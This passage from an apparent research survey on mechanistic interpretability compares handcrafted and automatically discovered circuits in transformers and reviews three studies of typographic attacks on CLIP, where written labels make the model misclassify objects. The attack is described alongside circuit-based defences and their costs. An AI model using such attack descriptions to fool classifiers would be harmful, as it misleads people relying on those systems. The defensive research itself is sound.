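These measures make sense only when both circuits consist of the same kind of unit. For example, if the handcrafted circuit has edges from head A to head C and from head B to head D, while the automatic one has edges from A to D and from B to C, the circuits contain the same heads but share no edges. Converting edges to heads usually makes circuits look more alike. In Hanna and colleagues' comparison, the edge similarity between circuits for unrelated tasks was often only 0.05 to 0.15.

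The conversion can also hide what a head does. Heimersheim and Janiak had manually found a circuit that predicts the next argument name in Python documentation, in which one head performs two functions at different positions. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* applied ACDC, which deletes edges that barely affect the output, to the same model. Conmy's group merged all positions to save time, so their circuit included the head but could not separate its two functions. Merging tokens in a ViT would similarly hide whether a head gathers information about stripes from neighbouring patches, carries it to the CLS token, or does both.

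Converting a circuit described as heads into a list of edges involves guesswork. Wang and colleagues described their GPT-2 circuit mainly as groups of heads that send information to other groups. Conmy and colleagues connected every head in one group to every head in the next and added the MLPs, which produced 1,041 edges. For the circuit that chooses a later year, the handcrafted version included all earlier connections to the queries of certain heads. These would have made up more than half of the edges, so Conmy and colleagues kept only the ones from early MLPs. So the people testing the algorithm at least partly decided which edges counted as correct.

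Features are even harder to convert, because a feature in the residual stream can contain contributions from every earlier head and MLP. A researcher could measure how much each component adds along the feature's direction and keep the largest contributors. Suppose one head supplies 40% of a stripes feature, an MLP supplies 35%, and 20 other components supply the rest in small shares. A cutoff of 10% reduces the feature to two nodes and drops the remaining 25% of the signal. If the same two components also supply most of a fence feature, both features become the same pair of nodes, which removes the distinction that made features useful. It is therefore better to convert circuits only to measure their overlap, and to test how well each one works in its original units.

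### What ACDC recovered in language models

In 2023, Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with several handcrafted circuits, including three in trained language models. In the best-known result, on the later-year task, ACDC selected 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. It also recovered all five component types in the handcrafted circuit. The table shows this result alongside two comparisons of heads.

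| Task | Handcrafted | ACDC | Shared | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a later year | 262 edges | 68 edges | 68 | 26% | 100% |
| Completing "John and Mary" sentences | 26 heads | 9 heads | 9 | 35% | 100% |
| Naming the next argument | 8 heads | 6 heads | 5 | 63% | 83% |

The 262 edges are Conmy and colleagues' own version of the later-year circuit. If that is the right reference, ACDC missed about three-quarters of it. The overlap is still far greater than chance would produce, since a random set of 68 edges would contain, on average, fewer than one of the 262. In the "John and Mary" task, the probability that nine heads chosen at random from GPT-2's 144 would all be among Wang's 26 is about 1 in 18 million.

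The nine heads were enough to complete the "John and Mary" sentences, but they didn't include the heads that make the right answer less likely. The circuit had 443 edges at a threshold low enough to recover some of those heads. The paper's appendix contradicts itself on whether the nine include the heads that attend to the previous word.

For the Python task, ACDC missed three of the eight heads, but Conmy and colleagues consider two of them irrelevant to the sentences they tested, and the third appeared in larger circuits. ACDC also found one additional head, which Heimersheim and Janiak had added later to improve their circuit's performance. Counting it as a mistake would lower ACDC's score for finding a useful head.

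These are individual circuits, and the agreement was much less consistent across all thresholds. The next table gives ACDC's AUC for edges. ACDC was set to preserve either the model's full output (measured by KL divergence) or its task score, and it used either values from corrupted inputs or zeros as replacements.

| Task | Full output, corrupted | Task score, corrupted | Full output, zeros | Task score, zeros |
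|---|---|---|---|---|
| "John and Mary" | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.539 | 0.447 |
| Later year | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.701 | 0.491 |
| Next argument | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.906 | 0.929 |

The circuit with 68 edges came from a run that used the task score, a setting with an AUC of 0.461. The circuit's perfect precision and the low AUC conflict less than they seem to, because Conmy and colleagues drew the curve pessimistically between the thresholds they had tried. Still, the low AUC makes this one circuit weak evidence that the method reliably finds what people find.

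Later papers reported closer agreement. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* uses a method that calculates, without patching, how much each head contributes to later ones, and can treat a head separately at each position. On the same three tasks, the method identified the handcrafted circuits' heads with an average AUC of 97%, largely because it was better at finding supporting heads and heads that work against the right answer.

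The closest precedent for images is in a convolutional network. Rajaram and colleagues' algorithm had 100% recall on the handcrafted car circuit in InceptionV1, but its fixed width of five neurons per layer limited precision to at most 40%.

### The handcrafted circuit as an answer key

All these scores treat the handcrafted circuit as correct. Conmy and colleagues warn that it may not be, since people probably included some unnecessary edges and missed more important ones. The Python circuit supports this warning. The full model scored the right argument an average of 0.48 logits above the highest-scoring wrong one. With only the 37 handcrafted edges working, it scored the right argument 1.6 logits below. Heimersheim and Janiak had suggested these edges but had no software for testing them individually. An ACDC circuit with 34 edges closely resembled theirs and did about as badly, at −1.7,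 while a larger ACDC circuit with 98 edges reached 0.32. Choosing the ACDC circuit that best matched the handcrafted one would have meant choosing the worse of the two.

Hanna and colleagues found a more extreme mismatch between overlap and faithfulness. They used EAP, which estimates the effects of edges from gradients, to find the smallest circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in Wang and colleagues' circuit. The EAP circuit had a faithfulness of 0%, while the equivalent circuit for the later-year task reached 51%. Having the right nodes doesn't help much if a crucial edge between them is missing, and counting shared edges gives that edge no more weight than any other.

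Hanna and colleagues also ran each of their nine circuits on the other tasks. Across all pairs, node overlap correlated strongly with faithfulness (0.86), mostly because nearly identical circuits worked on each other's tasks and very different ones didn't. For pairs with intermediate overlap, it predicted faithfulness poorly. The circuit for naming a word's category and the one for naming a capital's country had a node similarity of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the country task, but the country circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. No symmetric measure of overlap can predict both results. They suggest that researchers publish a score for every edge, so that comparisons can give more weight to important edges.

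Measuring an automatic circuit's overlap with a complete handcrafted one would reveal missing heads that work against the right answer, which a faithfulness test can overlook. Hanna and colleagues accept this in principle but would prefer a test of completeness that doesn't rely on a handcrafted circuit, because that circuit may itself be incomplete.

Researchers can settle some disagreements by testing the disputed edges. In the zebra example, the researcher chose five edges that the algorithm rejected, and the algorithm chose 15 that the researcher had overlooked or ruled out. Researchers could start from a circuit with all 35 edges, remove each group separately, and measure the effect on new photographs. If removing the researcher's five edges makes no difference and removing the algorithm's 15 halves the score, the researcher's circuit was probably wrong.

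### Models whose circuits are known

Compiled models have known circuits, but these are a reliable reference for only one type of ablation. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two small transformers compiled with Tracr, one that calculates the proportion of x's in a sequence and one that reverses a list. Their circuits have 10 and 15 edges. ACDC recovered both perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros. When it replaced them with activations from other inputs, its AUC fell to 0.679 for the first model and to 0.200, worse than guessing, for the second. This kind of failure can come from the mismatched ablations that Miller and colleagues criticised.

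Compiled weights are also much tidier than trained ones, so a discovery algorithm that succeeds on them may still fail on an ordinary model. InterpBench, a collection of small transformers that Gupta and colleagues released in 2024, is a compromise. Its models are trained, but the training forces chosen components to carry out specific parts of a known algorithm.

A researcher could test both methods against a known circuit by writing a curve detector into a ViT's attention layers, then asking one group to find it by hand and running an algorithm on the same model. Lepori and colleagues trained ViTs to store shape and colour in separate halves of each token's vector, so part of how these models are organised is already known. If an algorithm traced the comparison of colours mainly through the shape half, its circuit would clearly be wrong. But there is no known list of edges for these models,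 so they can't be used to check a whole circuit.

### More than one right circuit

Even a perfect test of faithfulness may not identify a single correct circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives a small example with three nodes and an input x between 0 and 1. The nodes compute

$$v_1 = \text{ReLU}(x), \qquad v_2 = \text{ReLU}(x), \qquad v_3 = x,$$

and the output is $v_1 - v_2 + v_3$, which equals x. Either $v_1$ or $v_3$ alone would give the same output, so there are two correct circuits with one node each and nothing in common. An algorithm that tries setting one node at a time to zero finds neither. Removing $v_1$ or $v_3$ from the full model changes the output to 0, and removing $v_2$ changes it to 2x, so the algorithm keeps all three. A person who noticed that $v_1$ and $v_2$ cancel out would probably choose $v_3$. The two circuits would then have a Jaccard similarity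 of 0.33, although both reproduce the model exactly.

To find out how common this is, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to check every candidate circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran each possible part of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that made no errors.

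They then interpreted the neurons in each circuit as logic gates and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. The same activations can fit more than one gate, depending on which values count as "on". For example, suppose a neuron's value is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if values above 0.5 count as "on", and AND if only values above 1.5 do.

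Méloux and colleagues also repeated the search in networks of different sizes. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. A ViT that distinguishes 1,000 classes might likewise have fewer alternative circuits for each class, but these networks are too small and simple to show whether it does.

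The 85 circuits only had to give the right outputs when run alone. Hanna and colleagues expect a circuit that is also complete to be more or less unique, and Méloux and colleagues likewise suggest that researchers should have to justify leaving components out. Stricter criteria would rule out some of the 85, but they may not leave just one. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) includes a theorem that, under certain assumptions, a language model can have disjoint circuits for the same task, so two correct circuits could have zero overlap.

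Bayat Makou and colleagues studied the problem in larger models. Their language models had to predict the next word in a repeated sequence, such as "D" after "A B C D … A B C". They ran ACDC on sequences of rare words, common words, two groups in between, and a mixture, using three samples of each. Removing the resulting circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of 75 cases, so nearly all the circuits passed a basic test of completeness.

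The circuits still varied a great deal. Circuits from two samples of equally common words had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.385 in the largest model and 0.795 in the smallest. Similarity was slightly lower, by 0.013 to 0.032, between circuits for words of different frequencies, which could suggest that the model handles rare and common words differently.

To test this, the researchers started with the edges that appeared for every type of input and added those found for only one type. The added edges improved accuracy on the other types by 81 to 97% as much as on their own type, while random edges barely helped. The added edges were therefore useful but interchangeable, not specialised to that type. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most types recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

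The researchers also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed that six of them used different components for each rule. The same tests detected this difference, so the earlier result wasn't just a failure to notice specialisation. However, the researchers didn't look for differences between token positions or features inside a component, and a ViT may behave differently from a language model.

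This changes what counts as good agreement between a handcrafted and an automatic circuit. A person's circuit can't be expected to match an algorithm's more closely than the algorithm's own circuits match each other from run to run. A similarity of 0.43 would be poor compared with the 0.6 to 0.8 that Vi-CD, the version of ACDC for ViTs, typically reaches when it is rerun on new photographs, but it would be higher than the similarity between ACDC's runs in the largest of these language models.

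Handcrafted and automatic circuits may sometimes differ because the automatic search combines several mechanisms. To avoid this, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* first groups inputs that seem to rely on similar mechanisms, then searches for a circuit in each group. If a ViT recognises some zebras by their stripes and others by their outline, a researcher who studied close-ups could find only the stripe circuit, while an algorithm that averages over all photographs would combine both mechanisms.

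### A fair comparison for a vision transformer

Researchers could compare the two approaches on one trained ViT, using a behaviour that both can handle, such as telling zebras from horses. A fair comparison would involve these steps.

1. Divide the photographs into one set for finding circuits and another for testing them. Add a third set with unusual examples, such as zebras in snow.
2. Agree on the units, the corrupted images and the measure of success. Everyone should use the same kind of ablation, and the test should keep only the selected edges working.
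3. Have at least two people or teams search by hand without seeing each other's results or the algorithm's. Run the algorithm repeatedly on different samples from the first set.
4. Compare circuits of the same size. If a handcrafted circuit has 60 edges, set the algorithm's threshold to return about 60, and report larger and smaller circuits separately.
5. Measure the overlap between people, between runs of the algorithm, and between people and the algorithm. Include random circuits that connect the image to the output, and automatic circuits for unrelated classes.
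6. Measure the faithfulness and completeness of every circuit on the photographs kept for testing, with a score for each image as well as the average.
7. Add the disputed edges to the shared ones and see what they contribute.

The last step would show why two circuits differ. The table gives three invented outcomes for circuits of equal size, scored by faithfulness.

| Edges left working | Interchangeable | Algorithm's extras unnecessary | Complementary |
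|---|---|---|---|
| Shared edges only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shared and random edges | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Handcrafted circuit | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Automatic circuit | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| All edges from both | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

All three outcomes could have the same Jaccard similarity. In the first, either set of extra edges works, so the two circuits probably carry the same information along different routes. In the second, the algorithm's extra edges are little better than random ones. In the third, each circuit contains useful edges that the other lacks.

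Researchers should also record how many hours people spent on each circuit, including time spent preparing images, choosing thresholds and pursuing hypotheses they later abandoned. An algorithm's running time does not include the time people spend choosing the task or explaining the result. If an algorithm finds a circuit in minutes and someone then spends 40 hours working out what its 60 edges do, researchers should compare the total with the time spent on a handcrafted circuit whose roles are already explained.

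Those explanations need a separate test. Before each intervention, the people who interpreted a circuit would write down what they expect, for example that replacing stripes with a plain brown coat will weaken one particular edge and leave another unchanged. Someone who doesn't know which circuit a prediction came from would then check it against the result. A list of edges with no explanation would provide no such predictions to check, even if it were perfectly faithful.

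## Three circuits for typographic attacks on CLIP

A typographic attack places text in an image so that a model reports the written word instead of the object. For example, CLIP may classify an apple as an iPod if someone tapes a paper label reading "iPod" to it. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) first described the attack. Learning to match images with captions taught CLIP to read as well as to recognise objects, and the two abilities can lead to different answers.

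Three groups have since extracted circuits for this behaviour, one made of attention heads, one of neurons and one of edges. None of the circuits is fully handcrafted. The attack is convenient to study because writing a word on a photograph produces a pair of images that differ only in the text, without the need to cut out an object and fill in the background. The researcher also knows which patches the text covers.

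### Heads that carry text to the CLS token

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) first looked for where in CLIP the written word becomes available to the classifier. They studied five ViTs, ranging in size from ViT-B to ViT-bigG. After each layer, they trained two simple classifiers on the CLS token, one to predict the object and one to predict the word written over it. The object became gradually easier to predict across layers. The word was hard to predict in the early layers, then became much easier in the second half of the model, with accuracy above 99% after the last layer.

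Attention layers raised both classifiers' accuracy, while MLPs tended to lower it, so the group looked for the circuit only among attention heads. This could leave out an important part of the computation, because the classifiers use only the CLS token, and an MLP that recognises letters in the patches doesn't affect that token until a head copies the result.

To rank the heads, the group wrote text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention went to it. For one photograph, the score is

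$$T = \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{text}} A_t}{\sum_{t} A_t},$$

where $A_t$ is the attention that the CLS token pays to patch t, and the lower sum covers all patches. The score leaves out the attention that the CLS token pays to itself. A head that puts 90% of its attention there, 8% on the text and 2% on other patches scores 0.8, the same as a head that puts 80% on the text and 20% on other patches. A high score therefore doesn't mean that the head copies much text. It could even come from a head that always attends to the bottom of the image.

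The next stage tests what the heads do. It uses photographs from ImageNet-100 with the name of a wrong class written at a random position. The algorithm

1. takes the head with the highest score that it has not yet tried,
2. removes it along with the heads already in the circuit, by setting what they add to the CLS token to zero,
3. skips the head if removing it does not improve accuracy on the photographs with text,
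4. otherwise adds it to the circuit, unless accuracy on clean photographs is now at least one percentage point below the original model's, in which case the search ends, and
5. also ends the search after ten skips in a row.

The table shows the results. For comparison, Hufe and colleagues also used software to find and blur the text in each image. The last column gives accuracy on a separate test in which CLIP had to pick the word shown in an image from a short list.

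| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy with text | With text blurred instead | Change on clean images | Words read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9% → 66.8% | 68.5% | +0.6 points | 55.5% → 25.0% |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9% → 72.2% | 75.1% | −0.2 points | 65.8% → 35.5% |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1% → 75.3% | 80.0% | −0.3 points | 63.5% → 51.3% |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7% → 68.8% | 79.6% | −0.7 points | 65.1% → 51.4% |
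| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9% → 78.6% | 80.8% | −0.3 points | 74.8% → 54.5% |

Removing a small share of the heads makes all five models much harder to fool and barely affects their accuracy on clean photographs. It also raises accuracy by 9 to 31 percentage points on three sets of photographs that contain real sticky notes and were not used to select the heads.

The main drawback is that the models become worse at reading text. This is evidence that the heads respond to text in particular, because a head that reacted to any object pasted onto a photograph would not necessarily help the model tell words apart.

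Hufe and colleagues also changed the heads' attention without removing the heads. Forcing them to attend more to the CLS token weakened the attack, and forcing them to attend more to the patches strengthened it. The highest-scoring head in ViT-B, in layer 6, normally attended more to patches when a photograph had text written on it. Some ordinary photographs had the same effect, and the group found watermarks and copyright notices in them.

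The paper doesn't report the effect of removing the same number of random heads. This control matters because removing random heads can also improve accuracy, as Gandelsman's group found with birds on misleading backgrounds.

### How much of Dyslexify people chose

Hufe and colleagues hypothesised that attention heads carry text to the CLS token. They chose heads as the units, designed the score, and decided how much clean accuracy they were willing to lose. An algorithm then ranked and selected the heads, which took about an hour for ViT-B on a data-centre GPU. The researchers describe one head in detail but do not assign separate roles to the others or trace the links between them. Dyslexify is therefore closer to an automatic search guided by a human hypothesis than to the circuit Wang's group built by hand in GPT-2.

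The automatic part has the same weakness as patching each edge separately. If two heads carry the same text to the CLS token and either one is enough to fool the model, the algorithm leaves out both, even though removing them together would stop the attack.

Hufe and colleagues also applied the same method to a version of CLIP trained to classify skin lesions, using lesion images to select the heads. On one set of melanoma images, added text lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and removing the selected heads raised it to 81.4%.

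### Neurons that read "red traffic light"

Rajaram and colleagues found a circuit for text in CLIP using functional connectivity, which scores the link between two neurons by how strongly they depend on each other. In their test, CLIP has to decide whether a traffic light is red or green while text in the image names the other colour.

They used 50 images to find the circuit and 100 to test it. Some showed real traffic lights, and others were unrelated ImageNet photographs with "red traffic light" or "green traffic light" written on them in varying fonts, colours and positions. Because the unrelated photographs contain the words but no traffic light, CLIP's response to the text can be separated from its response to the object. They tried circuits of different widths in three of CLIP's layers.

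Before the intervention, CLIP named the right colour in only 3% of the attacked images. Guessing would give 50%, so the model was almost always following the text. Removing 6% of the edges in layer 3 raised accuracy to 87%. A model that could use neither the text nor the colour would have scored about 50%, so CLIP must still have been able to detect the colour of the light.

The result is impressive but hard to generalise. It involves one choice between two answers, and the group doesn't say whether they chose the best layer and width on images separate from the test set. If they didn't, 87% is too high. They describe the intervention as minimally destructive but give no figure for CLIP's accuracy on ordinary images afterwards. They also report no random control for CLIP, although they ran one in their experiments with InceptionV1.

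The paper doesn't name the CLIP model either. CLIP has both convolutional and ViT versions. The description of numbered layers made of channels suggests a convolutional one, so this circuit may not belong to a vision transformer.

The intervention also tests only part of the circuit. According to the published procedure, the researchers set the circuit's neurons to zero in every layer and restore all other neurons to their original values. Restoring those neurons erases any effect that zeros in an earlier layer had on them, so only the zeros in the circuit's last layer affect the rest of the model. The experiment therefore supports the choice of neurons in that last layer but doesn't test whether the earlier neurons feed into them.

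### Edges in a CLIP ViT-B/32

Żukowska and colleagues looked for the edges that carry the attack using Vi-CD, which deletes edges that barely affect the output. They treated the photograph with text as the clean input and the same photograph without text as the corrupted one, because the behaviour depends on the text.

They tested 29 words on CLIP and extracted circuits for 13 that often fooled it, so the results below cover only effective words. The word "orange", written in large letters, made the model answer "orange" for 56.5% of photographs, while "projectile" never worked.

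To defend the model, the group did not delete the circuit's edges. They weakened the part of each signal that is associated with text, a technique known as steering. For each component that sends a signal along the circuit, they averaged the difference between its output with and without text, using 160 pairs of images. This gives a direction v for each patch. They then replaced the component's output h with

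$$h' = h - \alpha\,\text{ReLU}(c)\,v, \qquad c = \frac{h \cdot v}{\|v\|^2},$$

where α is the strength of the steering. For example, if h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), then c is 3, and a strength of 0.5 changes the output to (1.5, 4). If h is (−3, 4), the ReLU turns c into zero and the output stays the same.

The group tested large text, many small copies of a word, and text along the border of the image. Attack success is the percentage of photographs that CLIP labels with the written word.

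| | Large text | Small text | Border text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 39.1% → 2.8% | 39.4% → 1.6% | 39.5% → 3.1% |
| Accuracy on images with text | 34.7% → 50.0% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 34.4% → 45.0% |
| Accuracy on clean images | 57.0% → 55.8% | 57.1% → 55.7% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

The group reports results at the steering strength where attack success had fallen by 90%, so the loss of accuracy at that strength is more informative than the drop in attack success. Accuracy fell by only a little over one percentage point for large and small text, but by seven points for border text, which is about one in eight of the photographs that CLIP had classified correctly.

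Accuracy on images with text also stayed below the 57% that CLIP achieves on clean images. With large text and steering, CLIP gave the written word for 2.8% of photographs, the right object for 50.0%, and another wrong answer for the remaining 47.2%.

Żukowska and colleagues ran two controls. The first steered random sets of edges, each the same size as the circuit. This reduced accuracy about as much as steering the circuit did, but had a weaker and less consistent effect on attack success. The second steered only edges outside the circuit. Attack success hardly fell until the model's accuracy had begun to collapse, and strong steering up to the middle layers sometimes made the attack more successful. The circuit's edges are therefore much better targets for steering than arbitrary ones.

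It is less clear how specific the steering is to written text. One of the 13 words was "zebra". Steering reduced the success of large "zebra" labels from 24.4% to 1.2%, but it could also have made the model worse at recognising actual zebras. Checking this would require measuring accuracy on zebra photographs separately, because zebras are only one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Even if CLIP missed every zebra, its overall accuracy would fall by no more than about 0.1 percentage points. The group also reports results separately for each word, so it is unclear whether a circuit found with "zebra" would stop an attack with "espresso".

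### Why the defences cannot be ranked

The table compares the three experiments, with ViT-B as the example for Dyslexify.

| | Hufe and colleagues | Rajaram and colleagues | Żukowska and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Five CLIP ViTs | Unnamed CLIP model, probably convolutional | CLIP ViT-B/32 |
| Unit | Attention heads | Neurons | Edges between heads and MLPs |
| Who chose the parts | People chose the hypothesis and score, an algorithm chose the heads | An algorithm, from example images | An algorithm, from pairs of images |
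| Size | 8 of 144 heads | 6% of the edges in one layer | No edge count given |
| Intervention | Set the heads' output to the CLS token to zero | Set neurons to zero | Weaken the direction associated with text |
| Effect | Accuracy with text rises from 46.9% to 66.8% | Accuracy with text rises from 3% to 87% | Attack success falls from 39.1% to 2.8% with large text |
| Cost | Clean accuracy rises by 0.6 points, word reading falls by 30.5 | Not reported | Clean accuracy falls by 1.2 to 7.2 points |
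| Controls | Blurred text, but no random heads | None for CLIP | Random edges and edges outside the circuit |

The neuron circuit could raise accuracy by 84 percentage points because the traffic light attack had reduced CLIP's accuracy to 3%, so the size of the gain doesn't show that this circuit is the best. In Hufe and colleagues' test, text lowered ViT-B's accuracy from 74.4% to 46.9%, so a full recovery would add only 27.5 points. Attack success isn't comparable with either accuracy gain, since a model can stop reporting the written word and still be wrong about the object.

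The interventions would differ even if all three groups had used the same model and images. Setting a head to zero removes everything it sends to the CLS token, whereas steering removes part of a signal and lets researchers adjust the strength until the attack fails. Gently steering a large circuit could therefore reduce accuracy less than setting a small one to zero, even if the small circuit described the mechanism better.

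### Early layers or late ones

The accounts appear to disagree about where in the model the attack takes place. Hufe and colleagues found that the heads with unusually high text scores are all in the second half of the model, where the word written in the image also becomes easy to read from the CLS token. Żukowska and colleagues found that steering only the edges that end in early layers made attacks much less successful, and they conclude that text travels along identifiable routes in those layers. Rajaram and colleagues had their best result in layer 3, but if their model is convolutional, its layer numbers don't correspond to those of a ViT.

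*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) seems to support the late location. Liu and colleagues learned a separate set of sparse features for each head and looked for heads whose features respond to images that have nothing in common except text. They then stopped the CLS token from attending to the patches in those heads. Average accuracy across five CLIP models on a set of photographs with sticky notes rose from 55.1% to about 70%, compared with 66.1% for Dyslexify. But they searched only the last 20% of each model's layers, so they could not have found an earlier circuit.

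Liu and colleagues searched only the last 20% of layers. In a 12-layer ViT-B, that excludes layer 6, where Hufe and colleagues found the head with the highest score. The search still produced a working defence in all five models, so in ViT-B it is possible to weaken the attack without modifying the head that attends most selectively to text.

The early and late results can both be right if they describe successive steps. Early layers might detect letters and combine them in the patch tokens, and later heads might copy the resulting word to the CLS token. Hufe and colleagues measured only what reached the CLS token, while Żukowska and colleagues steered the patch tokens as well. If so, interrupting either step would stop the attack.

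Early steering might also work much as blurring the letters would. The direction it weakens is the difference between an image with text and the same image without it, and in the first few layers this difference may consist mostly of the letters' edges and contrast. Blurring stops the attack before the image enters the model, so the success of early steering may not show that the early layers contain a circuit for reading.

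Researchers could investigate this by running both methods on the same ViT-B/32, steering only the early edges and checking whether the late heads still attend to the text. If the heads do but no longer transmit the right word, the early layers probably help to identify words. If the heads stop attending to the text, steering may simply have made it undetectable.

### What a successful defence leaves unexplained

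*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* defines the defence task as finding a small set of components to suppress, so that the model resists the attack and otherwise works as well as possible. This is a sensible goal for a defence, but the resulting circuit may leave out components that the attack uses. If the text has to pass through ten components in a row, suppressing any one of them is enough, so the other nine would not appear in the circuit even though the attack can't work without them.

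Removing the circuits also seems to leave some text information in the models. In ViT-G, removing the 29 heads selected by Dyslexify improved accuracy by only about two-thirds as much as blurring the text did. ViT-bigG still read 54.5% of the words in the reading test after losing 26 heads. The remaining ability might come from heads that the search skipped or from backups that took over. Dyslexify also changes only the CLS token and leaves the text in the patch tokens, so Hufe and colleagues warn that systems such as LLaVA, which passes CLIP's patch tokens to a language model, may remain vulnerable.

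Blurring beat Dyslexify on attacked images in all five models, which also shows that a defence can work without any knowledge of CLIP's internals. Dyslexify still has a practical advantage, because it removes heads from the model once, while blurring requires running text-detection software on every image.

A faithfulness test would be more direct. It would disable everything in the model outside the circuit and check that a photograph of an apple with an "iPod" label still produces the answer "iPod". Vi-CD uses such a test to choose edges, but neither Hufe's group nor Rajaram's reports one for its CLIP circuit.

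Even a circuit that passed might respond to something other than the meaning of the word. Adding text to a photograph introduces new shapes and sharp edges as well as a particular word. Researchers could separate these effects by comparing a photograph that has "orange" written on it with the same photograph that has "espresso" written in the same font and position. Circuit edges that matter for this pair carry information about which word is written, while those that matter only when the text is removed completely may only detect the presence of writing.
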